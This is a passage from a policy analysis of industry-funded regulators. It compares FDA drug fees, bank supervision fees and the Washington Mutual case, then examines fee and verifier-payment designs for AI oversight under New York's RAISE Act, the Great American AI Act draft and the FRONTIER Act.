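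These possible harms have to be weighed against the gains to patients who got useful drugs earlier. Philipson and colleagues estimated how much later each drug would have reached the market without the Act, and used sales data to value the time saved. They put the total gain to patients and producers at $18 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even assuming that the Act caused every safety withdrawal after 1992 and that the withdrawn drugs had done no good, they estimated that only 56,000 life-years were lost.

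The comparison favours the Act, but the headline figures overstate the margin. The economists calculated the life-years gained by dividing a sum of money by the value of a year of life, rather than by counting people who lived longer. The range of 180,000 to 310,000 is based on a value of $100,000 a year. At $300,000, the highest value they considered, the gain falls to between 60,000 and about 103,000. Their estimate of the harm also leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market with inadequate warnings. Still, if the FDA had been too cautious before 1992, somewhat laxer reviews could have been an improvement.

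David Kessler, the FDA commissioner who helped establish the fees, told the watchdog group POGO that "on balance, the FDA is stronger" because of them, but warned that subtle biases could creep in. That seems a fair reading of the drug evidence, since the fees helped pay for a faster agency and researchers have not shown that industry funding by itself made its decisions worse.

### Supervisors who take turns

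Banks offer a better comparison because American regulators with different sources of funding examine the same banks. A bank can choose a federal or a state charter. State supervisors get most of their money from fees on the banks they oversee. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also examine state banks but don't charge them for routine examinations. If a state bank switches to a federal charter, the state loses that bank's fees.

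"Inconsistent Regulators" (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares state and federal supervisors, who take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Because they alternate on a fixed schedule, state supervisors can't have looked more lenient just because they examined healthier banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

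This is strong evidence that two regulators can apply the same rules differently, with serious consequences, but much weaker evidence about the effect of fees. State and federal supervisors differ in many ways besides funding, and the study linked the gap mainly to the greater weight that states gave to the local economy, and partly to their resources. A state that wants to protect local lending might be lenient with its banks no matter who pays the examiners. The study found no support for explanations based on self-interest, including the hope of a later job at a bank.

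Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela came closer to isolating the effect of fees in their working paper "Funding and Incentives of Regulators". Federal bank supervisors' fees rise with a bank's assets, but the rate on each additional dollar drops at set thresholds. For example, a bank might pay $100 for each extra million dollars of assets below a threshold and $80 above it. The regulator then gains less from the bank's growth above the threshold, although nothing else about the bank has changed. If supervision also changes at that point, fees are a likely reason.

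Kisin and Manela found that banks paying higher fees received more lenient supervision and took more risk. Of the studies here, theirs most directly supports the worry that fees make regulators lenient. However, their method is most informative about banks near the thresholds, and any other rule that changes at a similar size could distort the result. The regulators they studied also had budgets that grew with each bank's payment, so the finding may not apply to a fee with a fixed total.

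### Washington Mutual and its regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is the usual example of a regulator that depended too heavily on one firm. It oversaw savings banks, or thrifts, and charged them fees based largely on their size. Washington Mutual, the largest of them, supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue, according to a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In September 2008, Washington Mutual became the largest bank to fail in American history.

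OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but their superiors did little to make the bank fix its lending. The agency's director called the bank his largest constituent. In 2008, the OTS resisted when the FDIC wanted to give the bank a worse rating. The FDIC had a strong reason of its own to be strict, because it would have had to cover the insured deposits if the bank failed.

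Thrifts could also leave the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). But in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter to come under OTS supervision, which gave the agency a large new source of fees.

Even so, the case doesn't prove that the fees caused the leniency. The OTS also let a much smaller thrift, IndyMac, backdate an $18 million capital injection in 2008 so that it would appear better funded than it was. That looks more like a general habit of deferring to bank managers than a favour to the biggest payer. The Federal Reserve, which did not rely on examination fees, also failed to stop dangerous lending before the crisis. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the OTS and divide its work among the remaining bank regulators.

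### Three tests for any fee

The risk seems to depend on how the fee works more than on whether industry pays it. Three questions separate the cases.

| | FDA drug fee | OTS fee | EU platform fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm choose another regulator? | No | Yes | No |
| Do payers negotiate the terms? | Yes, every five years | Not formally | No, but they can sue |
| Does income depend on approvals or on one large payer? | Not directly | Yes, on Washington Mutual | No, because the total is fixed |

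Letting firms choose their regulator is probably the most dangerous feature, because a single firm can then punish a strict regulator by leaving. A drug maker has to give up the American market to escape the FDA, whereas a thrift only had to change its charter. Lawmakers can remove this incentive for leniency by having one body supervise the whole industry, or by making firms pay the same fee into a common fund whichever regulator they choose.

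Negotiation gives drug companies influence as a group. They cannot dictate individual approvals, but they help set the deadlines and priorities under which the FDA makes them. Patients' groups don't have the same position. When the latest talks ended, they asked whether the FDA would publish its proposed changes to the law along with the commitment letter, and the agency said only that it would consider doing so. A permanent fee, such as the EU's, would remove the industry's regular chance to bargain, but also the deadline that makes Congress re-examine the arrangement.

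The third test is how much money the regulator loses by saying no. The FDA collects the application fee even when it refuses a drug. Program fees, which are meant to supply 80% of fee revenue, apply only to approved drugs. But the FDA sets the rate to reach a revenue target, so approving another drug mainly spreads the same total over more payers. The FDA still has some incentive to approve drugs, because the target adjusts for workload, which could fall if the agency seemed too strict.

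A large payer is a danger to a regulator only if the regulator would lose the money when the payer left. Google paid about half of the first EU fee, a far larger share than Washington Mutual paid of the OTS budget. But if Google left, EU rules would shift its share to the other companies, up to their caps. The OTS had no such rule, so losing Washington Mutual would have caused a budget shortfall.

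## Which laws and proposals would make AI developers pay for oversight?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main US government office for testing advanced AI. It has about $15 million to spend in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, $10 million of that is an appropriation, and the rest is half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version.

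IFP estimated how many people each task would need, budgeted about $350,000 per technical employee including overheads, and added the cost of computing power and contractors. The staffing numbers are judgments, and IFP is arguing for a bigger budget. But the total is not extravagant, since the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The estimate may be too low for a regulator, because it covers research, testing and advice but not licensing or enforcement.

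Congress seems unlikely to provide that much soon. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026). A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million, the most that a procedural rule allowed. Industry fees could make up the difference, but they would not give CAISI more authority or protect its findings from suppression. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models.

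### New York's levy

New York has passed a law that charges AI developers for their own oversight. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires them to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law from 1 January 2027.

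Only a "large frontier developer" has to pay. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines this as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Profit isn't part of the definition, so OpenAI would probably owe New York a share even in years when its losses exempt it from the EU's platform fee.

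The levy is in section 1428 of the General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The department must charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act, "including all direct and indirect costs". Indirect costs would presumably include part of the department's spending on buildings, computers and management. Section 1428 does not cap the total charge or any one company's share, and it has no rule for handling surpluses. Developers' main protection is that the charges are tied to actual costs, which the department itself calculates.

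A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or to correct false information. That is $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. For late payment alone, the office can instead demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which might mean only the debt itself or might double it. The ban on operating is a much stronger reason to pay, if the state is willing to enforce it.

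### What "pro rata" could mean

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the RAISE Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. The new office can write rules to settle this, but none seem to be public with less than a month until the law takes effect.

Suppose that the office costs $10 million a year and five developers pay for it. Their revenues are $100 billion, $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. The largest is a conglomerate that earns only $10 billion from AI, while the others earn all their revenue from it. The bills under three possible allocation keys would be:

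| Total revenue | Equal shares | By total revenue | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 million | $5 million | $0.91 million |
| $50 billion | $2 million | $2.5 million | $4.55 million |
| $30 billion | $2 million | $1.5 million | $2.73 million |
| $15 billion | $2 million | $0.75 million | $1.36 million |
| $5 billion | $2 million | $0.25 million | $0.45 million |

All five firms could easily afford any of these bills. An equal share is 0.04% of the smallest firm's revenue and 0.002% of the largest's. Even IFP's $84 million would be 0.042% of their combined revenue. How the office divides the bill matters more for how much it depends on one company. If it divides the bill by total revenue, one firm supplies half the budget, more than three times the share of its regulator's revenue that Washington Mutual paid.

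If the largest firm left the state, the office could divide its costs among the other four. Each firm's bill would then double under revenue shares, but rise by only a quarter, from $2 million to $2.5 million, under equal shares. Equal shares are also easier to calculate, and because every payer earns more than $500 million, the usual objection that they burden small firms is weak.

Basing the fee on AI revenue would avoid charging a conglomerate for its advertising or cloud business, but the office would have to define that revenue. For example, if a search engine answers questions with a chatbot, the office would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. The European Commission's defeat in court over its method of counting users suggests that New York should put the whole formula in a regulation before it bills developers, even though the legal rules differ.

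### Two federal bills with very different fees

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). CAISI's director could also charge "reasonable fees" to large frontier developers and to independent verification organizations, the private bodies that CAISI would license to assess developers.

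The draft has several features common in cost recovery. CAISI's director would have to set the fees through public rulemaking and could not collect more than the agency's costs. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and CAISI could spend it without a further vote by Congress.

The draft allows the director to charge fees but doesn't require it. An unwilling director could leave CAISI short of money, much as the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau left that agency short by declining to request funds. Drug-fee law includes a condition that keeps Congress from replacing public money with fees. The draft has no similar condition, so lawmakers could cut the $100 million and leave industry to pay.

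The fees could also fund nearly everything CAISI does. Its duties would include testing foreign AI systems and listing occupations in which workers need AI training. Developers could reasonably ask why they should pay for such work as part of their own supervision.

Obernolte and Trahan had not yet introduced the draft when Transformer reported that its clause overriding state laws was too broad for most Democrats and had "all but killed" its chances in the current Congress. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a much smaller fee. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge instead of CAISI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires this official to charge large developers enough to cover "the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection sets up a register of developers, with a disclosure statement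 much like New York's.

A register is cheap to run. If it needed two employees at IFP's rate of $350,000 each and seven developers split the cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A developer that fails to file or pay faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, so after eleven days its penalties would exceed its annual fee.

The Under Secretary's other work would cost far more. The office would have 180 days to write minimum standards for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing verification organizations, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or safety plan is significant. It would also have to review incident reports and oversee the organizations it licensed. The fee covers none of this, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists no authorization of public money. Congress could still fund the office in the annual budget, but the bill sets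 ambitious deadlines without reliable funding for the staff who must meet them.

The bill could also undermine New York's levy. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name the RAISE Act as a target in their summary. New York can charge only for administering the Act's obligations, so it could charge for little if federal law removed most of them. A federal fee that funds only a register would then replace a levy that covers the full cost of state oversight.

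The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. It was referred to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan lists no later action (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 other or overlapping AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

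### Who should hire the evaluator?

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would probably spend far more on private assessors than on the government's fee. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its safety plan. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan is good enough.

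The bill has some serious safeguards. A developer may not make an auditor's pay depend on the results. A verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't revise it first. The organization can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix.

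But the developer still chooses and pays the organization that verifies it. The bill's section on verification does not stop a developer from replacing an organization that writes critical reports, although the Under Secretary might be able to add such a rule. There are few very large developers, so a verifier that loses even one could lose much of its income. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This may persuade more organizations to do the work, but it removes one of the usual penalties for doing it badly.

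Credit ratings are the best-known warning about this arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge the securities they wanted to sell. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency would go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings and then collapsed. AI verifiers would differ from rating agencies in that they would report directly to a regulator that could revoke their licences. But the rating agencies also had government approval, and it did not keep their ratings reliable.

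Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a compulsory common fund instead. The process would work like this:

1. A law requires companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their systems need.
2. A public body approves the fund's budget and fees, and an outside auditor checks its accounts each year.
3. Qualified evaluators submit plans and prices for each assessment.
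4. A committee working for a separate fund administrator chooses among them, and can rotate the work.
5. The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages, whatever it finds.

A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would not earn more by finding more problems, because higher pay would give them a reason to exaggerate. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests and investigations after incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block that work.

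The proposal follows several existing schemes but goes further than its main model, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board inspects the auditors of US public companies and is funded by compulsory fees from those companies. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the Board is a precedent for funding an oversight body through compulsory fees, but not for having an administrator assign the evaluators. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. But it does this only for selected firms, while the AI fund would have to arrange regular assessments for a whole industry.

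The fund would also be slow to build, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions it needs don't exist yet. If only two or three organizations can test the most advanced models, rotating the work among them won't create much competition. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI and might receive money from such a fund. Even so, separating payment from selection directly addresses the incentive that made credit ratings unreliable.

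### Would these schemes encourage leniency?

The drug and bank cases suggest that a fee is most dangerous when firms can choose their overseer, threaten its income, or negotiate the terms.

| Scheme | Can a firm choose another overseer? | Do payers negotiate the terms? | Does income depend on approvals or on one large payer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York levy | Not while it operates in the state | No regular renewal | Not on approvals, but one firm may pay much of the total |
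| Great American AI Act fees | No | Probably, since the law would expire after three years | Partly, on licences for verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act register fee | No | No regular renewal | No |
| FRONTIER Act private verifiers | Yes | Yes, in each contract | Yes, on keeping the developer as a client |
| Pooled fund | No | Not directly | Not on approvals, but there would be few payers |

The private verifiers carry the most risk, even though the bill that creates them has the least risky government fee. A developer can replace a strict verifier as easily as it can any other supplier, unless the Under Secretary forbids it.

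A less obvious weakness of New York's levy is that the whole industry can lobby Congress to replace state regulation with a weaker federal system. The Great American AI Act would come up for renewal after three years, when developers could bargain over fees and duties together. CAISI might also be tempted to license too many verifiers if it relied on their fees.

Under any of these fee designs, an AI regulator would depend on a handful of companies for all its money and much of its expertise. Those companies control the most advanced models and the records of how people use them, and they employ many of the specialists who understand them. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what outside evaluators could see and giving them very little time. An evaluator treated this way might soften its conclusions to keep its access, even if taxpayers funded it.

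Hiring experts is another problem. IFP argues that CAISI must pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum to compete with industry. CAISI has recruited from the companies it tests, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Such people may sympathise with former colleagues or hope to return to industry, but a regulator without them may not understand what it is regulating. Experience at a developer can also expose officials to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer.

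A tax on AI companies to fund oversight would loosen the financial link between the regulator and developers, because the money would go to the treasury and lawmakers would set the regulator's budget separately. That would bring back the risk that lawmakers appropriate too little each year. The tax would not reduce the regulator's reliance on developers for access and staff, which requires different remedies, such as giving the regulator a legal right to inspect models and paying enough to keep experts in government. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers broad access to developers' systems, records and staff. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay above the normal federal scale, a provision the later bill left out.
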